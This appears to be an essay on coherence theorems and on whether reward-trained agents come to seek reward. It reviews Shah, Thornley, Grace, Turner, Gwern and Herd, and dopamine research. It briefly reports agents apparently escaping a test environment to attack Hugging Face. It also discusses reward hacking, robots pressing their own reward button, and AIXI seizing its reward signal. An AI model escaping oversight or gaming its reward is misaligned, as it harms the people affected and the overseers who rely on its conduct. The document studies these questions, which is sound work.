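Suppose a project needs 100 steps, and each of a system's actions either completes a step or undoes one. If one action in ten undoes a step, ten actions produce a net gain of eight steps, and the system finishes after about 125 actions. If four in ten undo a step, ten actions gain only two steps, and the system needs about 500. If half of them do, it makes no progress on average, however clever each action is. A customer who pays per action would pay four times as much to use the 500-action system, so developers have a commercial reason to build the 125-action one, even if they don't know the theoretical arguments for coherence.

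This argument is stronger than Omohundro's because it assumes very little about the AI. It only requires somebody to measure whether systems get the work done and keep the ones that do. The AI doesn't need to notice its losses or be able to rewrite itself.

But selection by customers removes only the inconsistencies that affect the work. An accounting system with cyclic preferences about holidays would not lose customers over them. Selection also applies to the whole product, which may include a second model that checks the first one's work, a list of remaining tasks and a person who approves the result. A newspaper can publish accurate articles even though its reporters make mistakes, because editors catch them. One reply on LessWrong is that we should then expect coherent processes instead of coherent individual models. A coherent process can also pursue a bad goal, so that would be enough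 for many of the dangers people worry about, but it would not show that the model itself had become more consistent.

Finishing long tasks doesn't require having goals about everything, either. A chess program that considers only legal moves can beat any human without trying to distract its opponent or take over more computers.

### Any behaviour maximises something

Shah objects that even if the argument succeeds and an advanced AI does maximise expected utility, this tells us almost nothing about what the AI will do, because *any* behaviour maximises some utility function. For any agent, we can define a utility function that gives 1 to the action the agent would take after each possible history of the world, and 0 to every other action. The agent maximises this function perfectly. Shah's examples include a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always chooses the action whose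 name begins with "A". Neither has a goal in the ordinary sense, and nobody can exploit either of them.

The same trick can explain away a money pump. Grace notes that an airline hasn't cheated a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and pays again to fly home, because the traveller wanted to spend time in Paris and then go home. Similarly, the holidaymaker may have valued the series of swaps for its own sake.

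We could rule this out by requiring utility to depend only on the current state of the world, not on the history of swaps. That restriction makes the theorem more informative, but the theorem doesn't require it. Shah also notes that Omohundro defines an AI as a system with goals, so Omohundro's argument can't show that an intelligent system must have goals.

Shah argues that we can't infer dangerous goals from intelligence alone. The inference needs further premises, such as facts about what people choose to build and how they train it. He doesn't claim that anyone would build a twitching robot, and he thinks an AI with an explicitly written utility function would probably be goal-directed.

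The dispute resurfaced in 2026, when a commenter argued that Shah's objection leaves out how training works. The commenter's argument was that if an environment grades later outcomes, reinforcement learning penalises strategies that keep returning to where they started, so it would remove any preference for histories full of circular trades. The commenter mentioned the July 2026 attack on the company Hugging Face, which OpenAI later concluded its own agents had probably carried out. On this view, AIs with arbitrary preferences about each small decision would have been too incoherent to break out of their test environment.

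Another commenter replied that this supplies the missing premise instead of showing that the argument works without it. The case for danger needs a reason to think that the AI cares about outcomes before it can show what a very capable agent of that kind would do. This commenter strongly expects future powerful AIs to care almost exclusively about outcomes, partly because developers already train them on outcomes. But no theorem guarantees that they will, and the possibility that they won't might be useful to people trying to make AI safe.

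The reply seems right, and it makes the forecast depend on how developers train their systems, which they can change. In May 2026, another LessWrong contributor gave the example of a financial trading agent. Its utility function assigns 1 to copying a profit-maximising trader when that trader would act legally, and 1 to making no trade when that trader would break the law. This agent satisfies the axioms without seeking profit at any cost. Developers could train the profit-maximising trader first and then train a second agent to imitate only its acceptable actions, which the contributor guessed might roughly double the cost. The contributor acknowledged that if the original trader were far more capable than people, it might do serious harm before anyone could make the safer copy.

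### Avoiding losses with incomplete preferences

Thornley disputes an earlier step, the claim that agents must maximise expected utility to avoid guaranteed losses. His argument focuses on the completeness axiom.

An agent can violate completeness even though it always ends up choosing something, because it can lack a preference between two options without being indifferent between them. If someone is offered two pots of ten dollars each, she won't care which she gets, but if a dollar is added to one pot, she will want that one. If she is instead offered a Fabergé egg or her long-lost wedding album, she may have no preference, and adding a dollar to the egg may not give her one. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. No utility function can represent it, because the egg and the album would need the same utility, and the egg plus a dollar would then have a higher utility than the album, even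 though she doesn't prefer it.

The agent prefers the egg plus a dollar to the egg alone, but has no preference between the album and either of them. It starts with the egg and the dollar, and somebody offers to swap both for the album. Since it doesn't prefer what it has to the album, it may accept. Then somebody offers to swap the album for the egg alone, and it may accept again. If it accepts both swaps, it ends up with the egg but without the dollar.

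Thornley's solution is for the agent never to choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. An agent that follows this rule may still swap A+ for B. But if it is then offered A for B, it will refuse, because it has already turned down A+, which it prefers to A. Refusing doesn't go against its preferences, because it never preferred A to B.

The rule could trap an agent into choosing something it likes less than an available alternative if the agent didn't know what offers were coming. Suppose an agent has turned down X and now has to choose between Y and Z. The rule forbids Y because Y is worse than X, so the agent must take Z, even if Z is worse than Y and therefore also worse than X. An agent that knew the offers in advance would have kept X. Thornley's proof therefore assumes that the agent knows the offers in advance, can plan ahead and has transitive strict preferences.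 If an unexpected offer leads to a loss, he would blame the agent's ignorance, not its preferences.

Thornley considers a simpler rule, from John Wentworth's essay *Why Subagents?*, which tells the agent to swap only for something it strictly prefers. This keeps the agent from losing its dollar in the example above, because it never gives up A+ for B. But if it starts with A and can get A+ only by first accepting B, it refuses B and misses a free dollar.

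The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, in a 2022 book on money pumps, defends completeness by assuming that whether a choice is rational depends only on what can still happen afterwards. On that assumption, an agent holding B should ignore having turned down A+. Thornley replies that a prediction about AI needs a different assumption, that advanced systems *will in fact* ignore their past choices. It is hard to see why they would if remembering those choices protects them from losses. The argument that capable agents remove weaknesses that cause them losses supports adopting Thornley's rule just as well as completing their preferences. Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three axioms also assume completeness, so an agent with preferential gaps can resist those too.

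The rule works only if the agent keeps a record of what it has turned down, so a system that forgets everything between conversations could lose a dollar in each one. The rule also makes the agent's preferences harder to infer from its choices. Anyone who saw it refuse to swap the album for the egg would think it preferred the album, although the same agent might have kept the egg if the offers had come in a different order.

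A commenter objected that Thornley had defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly, since the theorems he lists are plainly relevant to coherence. The commenter also thought completeness was a reasonable assumption, and challenged him to describe a powerful, economically useful system without complete preferences. Thornley replied that he was working on it. This challenge matters more than the dispute over the definition, because Thornley shows that a capable agent *could* have incomplete preferences without being open to exploitation, but doesn't estimate how likely developers are to build one.

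Even an agent with complete preferences may fail to avoid waste. The statistician Leonard Savage proved a theorem that derives an agent's probabilities, as well as its utilities, from its preferences. *Savage’s Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima* (2026) shows that an agent can obey his axioms and still be indifferent between an option and one that is better in every possible case. For example, suppose a lottery draws a positive whole number, with no upper limit, and each particular number has probability zero. One ticket is worth 100 units of utility whatever happens. A better ticket is worth 100 + 1/n if the number drawn is n. The chance that n is at most 1,000 is a thousand zeros added together, which is still zero, so the better ticket's expected advantage is less than 1/1,000. The same reasoning shows that the advantage is less than 1/1,000,000, or any other positive number,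 so it must be zero and the agent is indifferent between the tickets.

*Savage Without Monotonicity*, a 2026 paper for the machine learning conference ICML, describes a similar conflict. But a commenter on the earlier essay pointed out that most modern probability theory rules out lotteries like this one. The essay's author agreed that the problem then disappears, though the theory covers fewer of the options Savage wanted to include. The result is a good reason not to say that the axioms guarantee an agent will avoid waste, but a much weaker reason to expect waste from a real AI system, which has finite memory and distinguishes finitely many outcomes.

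### Whether AI will avoid exploitation

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) rejects every step of this argument. Riley Harris's summary of the paper divides the argument into three claims: that AI will avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and that we can predict the behaviour of agents that maximise expected utility.

A capable agent may knowingly keep a weakness, so even the claim that AI will avoid exploitation, which looks the safest, may not always hold. Shah allows for this when he says that some failures of coherence may not be worth fixing. If a shop's pricing software can lose £3 to a customer who buys and returns three products in a particular order, and one customer a year discovers this, a sensible owner would leave the flaw in place rather than spend £1,000 on a repair.

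Bales still thinks the failed argument is instructive. He recommends using several models of advanced AI and asking what goals such AI will have, which seems a better use of effort than trying to prove that it maximises something. Knowing whether a cleaning robot's goal is clean floors or points would help far more in predicting what it will do than a proof that it satisfies the four axioms.

### How strong the pressure is

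Grace accepts Shah's point that coherence is logically compatible with any behaviour, but she thinks logical possibility is the wrong test. An incentive can make some behaviours more likely than others even if it rules none out.

She also denies that an agent is coherent just because an outsider can invent a utility function for it. In one of her examples, an assistant program agrees to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and finally accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. It now pays $6 for a membership whose morning classes the user can't attend, when it could have had the ordinary membership for $5. An outsider could say that the program likes agreeing to things. But if it cares about gym access and money, and weighs them differently in each comparison, then the program, its owner and its developer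 all have a reason to change how it behaves.

Another example shows why what happens inside an agent matters. Two couples are sitting in parked cars. One is enjoying a conversation, and the other is arguing about whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The cars are behaving in the same way, but only the second is likely to drive off once the couple inside agrees where to go.

Grace expects agents that become more coherent to stay close to their original goals. For example, a creature that trades inconsistently, treating a red ball as worth anything from ten to fifteen blue balls, is more likely to settle on a value of about twelve than to start wanting to ride dolphins or twitch. It will then waste less and get more of what it already wanted, much as a company does when it stops replacing its chief executive with someone who reverses every policy. She therefore thinks a push towards coherence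 is usually also a push towards goal-directed behaviour.

The argument is plausible for agents that already have something like preferences about the world. It gives much less reason to expect other systems to develop such preferences, although Grace thinks their makers' preferences could have a similar effect. Suppose an AI values red balls at $15 on Tuesdays and $10 on other days. Those values are consistent, so the AI has no reason of its own to change them. But if its owner never wants to pay $13 for a ball, she will want to change the AI once it pays that much on a Tuesday.

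Nobody knows how strong the pressure towards coherence is. Grace observes that it hasn't made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years, and people still violate the independence axiom in well-known experiments. She adds that computers have quickly learned things that took biological and cultural evolution far longer, so human history may be a poor guide. Humans may also have faced pressure towards incoherence, because hypocrisy can be useful to a social animal. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) likewise finds that there is some pressure towards coherence, but that coherence isn't inevitable.

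The pressure to fix an inconsistency should depend on how much harm it does each time, how often it comes up and how hard it is to fix. A £3 mistake costs £30 over a decade if it happens once a year, but £3,000 a day if it happens a thousand times a day, and at that rate somebody will investigate. We should therefore expect capable agents to become very consistent in the activities they repeat and to stay inconsistent in ones that rarely matter.

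Capability makes errors easier to find and repair, but it also gives the agent more activities, and therefore more pairs of activities that can conflict, as Sohl-Dickstein argued. We can't tell from theory alone which effect is larger. Grace's argument makes it reasonable to expect some improvement in coherence where mistakes have serious consequences and feedback is good, but it doesn't justify confidence that a highly capable AI will be coherent in everything it does.

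### Consistency and the pursuit of reward

The claim that consistency helps agents in some environments is well supported, since inconsistent agents can lose resources to money pumps and unfinished projects. It is harder to say whether capable agents will become consistent, because that depends on the environments they work in and what their makers reward. Even if consistency certainly helps and capable agents certainly become consistent, it would not follow that they pursue reward.

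Suppose the robot that earns points for putting rubbish in a bin discovers the button that awards points directly. A robot that cares about clean floors predicts that pressing the button would leave the rubbish where it is, so it gives that plan a value of 0 and picks up the rubbish. A robot that cares about points predicts a gain of 1,000 and presses the button. Both robots can satisfy all four axioms, and nobody could pump money out of either.

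Shah draws the same distinction when he treats wireheading as a problem with explicit reward maximisation. Wireheading typically arises when an AI considers changing how it evaluates actions and judges the change by the *new* standard, under which anything might score highly. He cites Daniel Dewey's argument that the problem goes away if the AI judges the change by its existing standard.

If anything, consistency should make the robot that wants clean floors harder to tempt, because it would refuse the button every day instead of picking up rubbish on Monday and pressing the button on Tuesday. If Omohundro is right that such systems protect their goals, it would also resist any attempt to make it care about points. The axioms do not describe how learning shapes goals, so we can't use them to predict whether training with points produces a robot that wants points or one that wants clean floors.

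## Whether a reward-trained agent comes to seek reward

A robot trained with points for binning rubbish behaves the same on an ordinary day whether it wants clean floors or points. To predict what it will do when it finds the button that awards points, we need to know how training with points changed it.

### What reward strengthens

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner imagines someone who goes for pizza with friends after work. When she takes a bite, the taste triggers reward in her brain, and a process called credit assignment identifies the recent thoughts and decisions that led to it and makes them more likely in similar situations. They include thoughts such as "the pizza shop is nearby" and "it'll be fun to hang out with my friends". Few of them are about reward, so the evening does little to make her act for the sake of reward in future.

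The argument's premises are that reward strengthens whatever thinking came before it and that an agent learning a task is mostly thinking about the task. If both are true, training should produce an agent that cares mainly about things like pizza and friends.

The first premise is easiest to see in REINFORCE, one of the training methods Turner has in mind. A neural network gives each possible action a probability, and a program picks an action at random according to those probabilities. The program then changes the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, by

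Δw = α · r · ∇log π(a),

where π(a) is the probability the network gave to the chosen action, ∇log π(a) is the change in the weights that makes that action more likely, r is the reward and α is a small constant. If a reward of 1 raises the probability of binning a crisp packet from 0.50 to 0.51, a reward of 2 raises it to about 0.52, and a reward of 0 leaves it at 0.50. The reward only sets the size of the adjustment. The method works just as well on a network that has no means of detecting r.

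Turner accepts that some agents could come to seek reward. If the woman had been thinking "this pizza is going to be so rewarding", credit assignment would have strengthened that thought, and she would have become slightly more inclined to act for reward. Enough evenings like this would lead her towards wireheading. But even then, she would also have been thinking about where the shop was, and the reward would have strengthened those thoughts too.

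### Why a clever agent might leave the button alone

Suppose the robot learns that a person has been pressing a button to reinforce its behaviour, and it considers pressing the button itself. It correctly predicts that this would make it press the button more often. Turner asks why it would want that. Its past rewards strengthened its habits of noticing rubbish and picking it up, and those habits give it no reason to press the button.

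The robot may even have a reason not to press the button, because pressing it could turn the robot into something that no longer cares about clean floors. Turner thinks this is why people usually don't wirehead. Someone who cares about dogs, for example, doesn't want to stop caring about them.

This part of the argument depends on the order of events. A robot that hits the button by accident early in training, before it can predict the consequences, may get hooked. Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the robot can model what the button does, and he compares this to keeping cocaine out of a crib. He thinks an agent that acquires other values first, and is clever enough to protect them, will usually keep them.

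His conclusion is also about what agents *primarily* want. He expects intelligent agents to have some weaker desires for reward, as many people seem to, but he doesn't expect them to be reward optimisers, which would reliably give up the achievement for the reward.

### Where training might favour reward-seeking

According to textbook theorems, certain learning methods eventually find the behaviour that earns the most reward. Suppose a learner earns 1 unit of reward a day at home and discounts future reward by 10% for each day of delay. Staying at home for ever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If a drug twenty days' journey away gives 1,000 units, it is worth 1,000 × 0.9²⁰, or about 122, today. Value iteration, one such method, passes the drug's high value back from each situation to the ones that lead to it, until it reaches the learner's home and the learner leaves to get the drug.

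The guarantee holds only if the learner knows what every action leads to. Turner points out that an AI that tried every action to find out would soon destroy itself, so real agents leave most possibilities unexplored and may never try the drug or the button.

A more serious objection is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, so it should produce agents that want reward. Turner answers that evolution selected for biological fitness but didn't produce animals that want fitness. Selecting for reward also selects for anything that always accompanies it. If an agent can earn reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object in its world, then an agent that wants red objects gets as much reward as one that wants reward.

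A critic in the discussion under Turner's essay replied that this works only if the reward matches the task perfectly, which it almost never does. Suppose the robot's supervisor can't see under the rug. Binning a piece of rubbish takes five minutes and sweeping it under the rug takes one. In an hour, a robot that wants clean floors earns 12 points, while a robot that wants points earns 60, so training favours the second.

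I expect training with imperfect grading to give an agent a goal its designers didn't intend, but that goal need not be the reward signal itself. For example, a robot that wants *no visible rubbish* also earns 60 points, and it has no interest in the button.

Training on a broad range of tasks may push an agent further towards seeking reward. Turner concedes that an agent that learns to solve mazes and write sonnets might strengthen its thoughts about reward on every task, but its thoughts about mazes only on maze tasks. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* similarly argues that AI systems may come to seek high scores in training because a single goal that applies in every context gets reinforced in more situations. But a general wish to do what the user asked also applies to every task, so broad training favours general goals rather than reward in particular.

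The second premise, that a learner is mostly thinking about the task, is weaker for language models than for people. People love their friends long before they hear about dopamine, but a language model has read about reward before its reinforcement learning begins. Turner, who posts online as TurnTrout, has withdrawn one of his original arguments for this reason.

In a note added in 2023, he also limited the essay's scope to model-free policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE, which adjust action probabilities directly. He expects similar conclusions for many systems that plan, and suspects that the answer depends on how much of a system's computation consists of searching through options when it acts. AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that explicitly maximises reward, is the extreme case. He agrees that it would seize its reward signal and kill anyone in the way, but doubts that any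 real training process leads towards it. People do plan, at least for important decisions, so the essay's conclusions may not apply to them.

### A simple trainer can produce a learner that tracks reward

The LessWrong question *When is reward ever the optimization target* asks which learning methods produce agents that optimise reward, and names Gwern as Turner's opponent. The reply usually credited to Gwern accepts Turner's description of the training method but denies that this description tells us what the trained agent is like. Evolution can't plan, but it produced people who plan their moves in Go because they want to win. A model-free training method might likewise produce an agent that plans, or that learns in a cleverer way than the method does.

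His example is a two-armed bandit, a slot machine whose left and right arms pay out at different rates. An engineer uses REINFORCE to train a small network that has no inputs and outputs a choice of arm. Left pays better, so the network learns to choose left. The engineer then freezes the weights and swaps the payoffs. The network keeps choosing left indefinitely, because it receives no information that could change its choice. If training resumes, the network has to unlearn its old preference gradually, and must do so again after every later swap.

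The engineer now trains a recurrent network, which carries information forward from one turn to the next, and gives it its past rewards as an input. The training method is the same, but the payoffs swap from time to time during training. The engineer then freezes the weights again and swaps the payoffs. This network chooses the wrong arm perhaps five times before switching to the other one, even though its weights haven't changed.

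Some invented numbers show why the change is abrupt. Say the good arm pays 75 per cent of the time and the bad arm 25 per cent, and that before any failures the odds that the arms have swapped are 1 to 100. A failure is three times as likely on the bad arm (0.75 against 0.25), so each failure in a row multiplies the odds of a swap by three:

| Failures in a row | Odds that the arms have swapped |
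|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 100 |
| 1 | 3 to 100 |
| 2 | 9 to 100 |
| 3 | 27 to 100 |
| 4 | 81 to 100 |
| 5 | 243 to 100 |

Switching becomes the better choice only after the fifth failure. This calculation ignores the chance that the swap happened partway through the failures. A network that behaves as if it did the calculation earns much more than one that can't adapt. Over the 100 turns after a swap, the network that can't adapt wins about 25 times, while one that switches after ten turns wins about 70 times. Training with regular swaps therefore favours networks that can switch.

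Experimental evidence supports the idea that networks learn something like this calculation. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues compared trained networks with ideal statistical reasoners on prediction and bandit tasks. They found that the two behaved alike and had a similar computational structure.

The network can do better still if it receives a label that identifies the arm that gives reward. It can then learn to follow the label and switch arms without failing first, just as a person told that the cheese has moved goes straight to the new place. The trainer never represented the arms or the label and only multiplied adjustments by rewards, but it produced an agent that works out where the reward is.

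### Reward as information

In a comment on *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*, Rohin Shah called results of this kind "extremely basic RL theory". The agent can't see which arm is better, so any good strategy for the task has to depend on what happened before, and it is unsurprising that training finds such a strategy.

This makes the example look less like evidence of a desire, though it doesn't refute Gwern's point that the trained agent can adapt in ways the trainer can't. Gwern himself notes that after the recurrent network has solved the problem, an engineer could replace it with one line of code that repeats the last choice if recent rewards add up to more than some threshold, and otherwise switches. That line tracks reward very well, but few people would say that it values reward for its own sake.

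The network's record of past rewards may work like a car's fuel gauge. A driver checks the gauge constantly and changes her plans when it drops, but her goal is to reach Leeds, and she would be annoyed if someone jammed the needle at full. Similarly, even if the network's behaviour depends closely on its record of past rewards, that doesn't tell us whether it seeks reward.

De Font-Reaulx puts this distinction into mathematical form. In the standard model of reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a number r, which also defines what it should maximise. In his alternative, a hidden quantity θ determines how valuable each outcome is, and the agent uses r as an observation to estimate θ. He adds that, under simple assumptions, ordinary temporal-difference learning still finds the right values if r is correct on average. It doesn't if r is systematically misleading, as when sweetness is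 the signal but healthy eating is what matters. Both types of agent would switch arms after five failures, and they behave differently only when they have reason to think the signal is false.

The bandit can't provide that test, because its arms deliver only reward. A better test would have a good arm that releases a food pellet and also switches on a light, with training that rewards the network whenever both happen. Later the engineer would offer one arm that gives only the pellet and another that gives only the light. If the light stands for the reward signal, a network that can detect both and reliably chooses the light is behaving like a reward optimiser. Gwern's recurrent network is like one that can detect only the light. Such a network will also choose the light, but that is little evidence that it seeks reward, because it can't tell that the pellet is missing.

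The same problem arises in a dispute about AlphaZero, a program that plays Go and chess by searching through possible moves with help from a trained network. Turner doesn't expect systems of this type to optimise reward, because the search relies mostly on the network's estimates of how good a position is. The opposing argument is that those estimates come from wins and losses, and that further search corrects them. Go programs of this kind will give up territory when they are ahead to make victory safer, because their reward depends only on winning, not the margin. This is good evidence that they aren't trying to maximise territory, but it doesn't show whether they are pursuing winning or the reward for winning, because the two always occurred together in training.

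So the reply shows only that a trained agent may plan for reward even if the trainer doesn't. To show that an agent pursues reward for its own sake, someone would have to offer it a choice between the reward signal and whatever used to come with it.

### Herd's view that people optimise for reward badly

Seth Herd, who did cognitive neuroscience research focused on dopamine, thinks people would fail such a test only because they are bad at seeking reward. His answer to *When is reward ever the optimization target* starts with facts that seem to favour Turner. People sacrifice their lives for others, and they usually say they would refuse the experience machine, an imaginary device that gives its user a lifetime of wonderful experiences. Herd asks how this fits with the fact that people plan, since planning is supposed to aim at reward.

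His explanation is that people choose by crudely predicting future reward. They imagine a few vivid outcomes, notice how good or bad each one seems, and take a rough average. More rational and capable people should predict more accurately and so pursue reward more strictly. He expects the same of AI systems that plan, unless their makers take great care to prevent it.

Suppose a father is deciding whether to enter the machine. It would give him 1,000 excellent days worth 1 unit of reward each, whereas 1,000 days of his ordinary life are worth 0.5 each. He pictures three of the excellent days, and then he pictures his daughter crying because he has gone, which feels like −50. The average is (1 + 1 + 1 − 50) ÷ 4, or about −12, so he refuses. But he would be inside the machine and would never see her cry. He would actually receive 1,000 units with the machine and 500 without it. On Herd's account,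 he has made a mistake that a better forecaster would avoid.

This is a real possibility, because people misjudge how they will feel and give too much weight to whatever comes easily to mind. Herd also points to rich, sophisticated pleasure-seekers who say they love new experiences, which he takes as a sign that they have stopped caring about most of the specifics. He acknowledges that his answer rests on theory, and he offers no data on whether more capable people are more likely to accept the machine.

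The theory struggles to explain why a father who understands the offer would refuse it. He might say, "I know I'd never find out, but she would still be crying." He agrees that he won't suffer, so he isn't refusing because he overestimates his future suffering. Herd could answer that the picture of his daughter is so vivid that knowing he won't suffer doesn't weaken it, but then any refusal would fit the theory.

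Being better at prediction also doesn't mean wanting reward more. A cleverer father can better predict both the reward he would get from the machine and his daughter's next twenty years without him. If he cares about her, his extra ability makes the machine less appealing. Better planning would make people pursue reward more strictly only if they were already planning for reward, which is the point in dispute.

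### Able people who choose something else

A commenter replying to Herd in the same thread quotes at length from *The Life-Goals Framework* (Gloor, 2022), which describes another way in which capable people organise their desires. The commenter doubts that Herd's trend exists and argues that it must be weak if it does, because it is easy to find very rational people who choose against reward when it conflicts with what they care about most. The commenter also suggests that some committed pleasure-seekers are less sophisticated than they seem, since they wrongly assume that every intelligent person shares their values.

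A slight tendency for more able people to take the machine wouldn't make reward the target, either. Suppose 10 per cent of the least able people would take it and 20 per cent of the most able would. The most able would be twice as likely to accept, but four in five of them would still refuse. The reply draws an analogy with musical taste, where an intelligent fan of Korean pop would not be making a mistake even if intelligent people liked classical music slightly more often.

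Gloor accepts that people's goals begin in their needs. Someone may take up medical research because she wants respect, but if it becomes what he calls a life goal, her idea of success no longer depends on why she took it up. She would then rather see a rival cure the disease than win a prize for a cure that doesn't work. The planning part of her mind has come to identify with the goal more than with the need that led her to it. This resembles Turner's account of pizza and dogs, except that in Gloor's account both reflection and reinforcement fix the goal.

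He also argues that even a consistent pleasure-seeker needs this ability. If she wants as many happy days as possible, her best plan may be to spend decades working on ways to extend her life, with little enjoyment in the meantime. Only her distant future self would benefit, which he says can feel like living for someone else. To carry out the plan, she has to separate her long-term planning from her wish for pleasure now, and she could then use that ability for some other purpose.

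Herd could fairly say that a person who gives up pleasure today for more of it later is behaving as a strict reward optimiser would. Gloor's argument allows for such people, but it gives a reason to expect that more able people can pursue a wider range of things, and so end up with different goals.

### What each view predicts

The views differ on what happens when someone offers a person reward without its usual cause, and on the effect of ability. Gwern's argument appears twice below because the bandit example supports only its cautious version.

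| View | Offered reward without its usual cause | As ability rises |
|---|---|---|
| Turner | Most people refuse if it would cost them something they value | Refusal becomes firmer, because people foresee how the signal would change them |
| Gwern, cautious version | No general prediction; it depends on what past experience favoured | People find new sources of reward faster |
| Gwern, strong version | People who understand the offer accept | Acceptance becomes more common |
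| Herd | Many refuse because a vivid loss distorts their estimate | Acceptance becomes more common |
| Gloor | People divide according to what they hold dear | Little or no trend towards acceptance |

A single round of refusals can't distinguish Turner's view from Herd's, because both predict refusals. A more informative experiment would vary how the offer is made. The experimenter could describe the family's grief vividly to some people and in one dry sentence to others, give everyone time to think, and check that they understand they would never feel the loss. If Herd is right, the dry description and the extra time should increase acceptance, especially among the people who reason best. If Turner is right, people who understand the offer better should refuse it at least as often.

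The offer would also have to distinguish Herd's view from Turner's. Herd treats fun as frequent, strong bursts of dopamine, so a machine that supplies fun supplies the reward signal. Turner separates pleasure from the signal and accepts that most people would trade a pizza for the pleasure of eating it. If people accepted a pleasant pill in place of lunch, that would fit both views, but if they accepted it in place of their children, that would count heavily against Turner's.

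Even a clear result might not apply to AI. One critic in the discussion of Turner's essay doubted that all human desires come from reward learning, citing the fear of death and the wish for one's children to succeed as examples that seem to fit the theory badly. If evolution built in such desires directly, a father's refusal shows that he has them, but it is much weaker evidence about an agent whose goals all came from training.

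## Whether people choose reward over the things they value

Turner and Herd disagree about what people would do if they were offered reward without its usual cause. No one has tested this directly, because that would take a device that delivers the brain's learning signal and nothing else. But there is indirect evidence from electrodes that surgeons have put into the brain's reward system, from addictive drugs, which act on the same system, and from studies that ask people whether they would plug into imaginary machines. Each of these offers people something slightly different, so to interpret the evidence we first need to know what the reward system does.

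### What dopamine neurons respond to

*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) reviews recordings from single dopamine neurons in monkeys. In one task, a small light came on, and the monkey touched a lever and got a drop of juice. At first, most of the neurons fired a short burst when the juice arrived. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice.

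The temporal-difference rule described earlier predicts this. Say the juice is worth 1 and the trained monkey has learned to expect it, so the light has a value of 1. Two trials show what happens to the prediction error δ:

- On the first trial, the light comes on unexpectedly, so δ = 0 + 1 − 0 = 1. Then the juice arrives as predicted, and δ = 1 + 0 − 1 = 0.
- On the second trial, the light again gives δ = 1, but the monkey makes a mistake and gets no juice. Now δ = 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

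The neurons likewise fired at the light and did not respond when the expected juice came. When the juice was withheld, their firing fell below its normal rate at the moment the juice was due. *Dopamine reward prediction error coding* (Schultz, 2016) reports that most dopamine neurons in the midbrains of humans, monkeys and rodents signal reward prediction errors.

This makes "people maximise dopamine" an odd claim. Expected juice tastes the same as unexpected juice but produces no burst. An agent that wanted the bursts would benefit from forgetting which rewards were coming, and people don't usually try to do that. If people maximise a learning signal, a better candidate is r, the reward that the brain compares with its prediction.

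But then something has to supply the reward, r, and nature provides no score. Juechems and Summerfield call this the "reward paradox". They propose that the brain calculates reward from its own needs. Suppose a monkey's hydration is 4 and its desired level is 10. A drink that raises it to 6 shrinks the gap from 6 to 4, so the reward is 2, the same as the amount of water. Once the monkey reaches 10, more water is worth nothing. Experimenters usually stop before then, because a monkey that has had enough won't work for juice, so in most laboratory studies the animal appears to be maximising juice.

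De Font-Reaulx thinks the problem is that reward is expected to meet two requirements. It should be simple enough for an innate signal to supply, and it should be something a person could be trying to achieve. Sweetness meets the first requirement, and the wellbeing of one's children meets the second. He objects to theories that identify reward with the satisfaction of acquired goals, among which he counts Juechems and Summerfield's, because people presumably learn those goals, and learning already needs a target. He proposes instead that the signal is only evidence of value, which allows reflection to change what someone wants. For example, a man who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading that it contains 600 calories, though he hasn't tasted anything. A reward-maximising planner could also want it less if it predicted feeling ill, so this example alone doesn't rule out reward maximisation.

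### Wanting without liking

In the 1980s, the dominant theory was that dopamine produced pleasure, and neuroscientists moved away from it only gradually. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, describe the experiments that changed their minds. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as babies do, so researchers can judge how much a rat likes a taste without making the rat work for food. Berridge and his colleagues destroyed 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the relevant parts of some rats' brains. These rats never voluntarily ate or drank, but they licked their lips normally when researchers put sugar solution in their mouths. In other rats, stimulating the dopamine system made them pursue and eat more food without seeming to like it more.

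Robinson and Berridge call the dopamine-driven pull towards a reward "wanting", in quotation marks, to distinguish it from an ordinary conscious wish. "Liking" is the pleasure of having the reward. *Liking, wanting, and the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction* (2016) attributes "wanting" to large, robust brain systems and "liking" to smaller, more fragile ones that don't depend on dopamine.

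The separation appears in people too. Patients with Parkinson's disease, which depletes dopamine, gave milkshakes normal ratings even when they were apathetic about getting them. In another study, cocaine users could press one button for a dose of cocaine too small to feel and another for salt water. They pressed the cocaine button more, even though they said that both buttons delivered salt water and that they were choosing equally between them.

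Robinson and Berridge explain addiction as an increase in "wanting" with no matching increase in "liking". Repeated drug use makes some people's dopamine systems respond more strongly to the drug and to reminders of it, and this lasts for months or years after they stop. A person can then feel an intense urge for a drug they no longer expect to enjoy and hope to give up.

The difference between wanting something and enjoying it is awkward for any theory on which people maximise one quantity. Suppose a cocaine user's enjoyment would be 3 out of 10 for a dose and 8 for dinner with his sister, but his desire is 9 for the cocaine and 5 for the dinner. If he takes the cocaine, he fails to maximise pleasure. Saying that he maximises "wanting" instead comes close to saying that he does whatever he feels most driven to do, which would fit almost any behaviour. It also leaves out his hope of giving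 up cocaine.

It is less clear how often wanting and reward diverge in ordinary life. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025) argues that wanting normally depends on how rewarding something is, and that the exceptions often involve artificial interference with dopamine, as in addiction to amphetamine or cocaine. If so, a single quantity may describe ordinary choices, such as what to have for lunch, reasonably well, but it would still fail to describe addiction, which most people would cite first as evidence that humans chase reward.

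### Rats and people who stimulate their own brains

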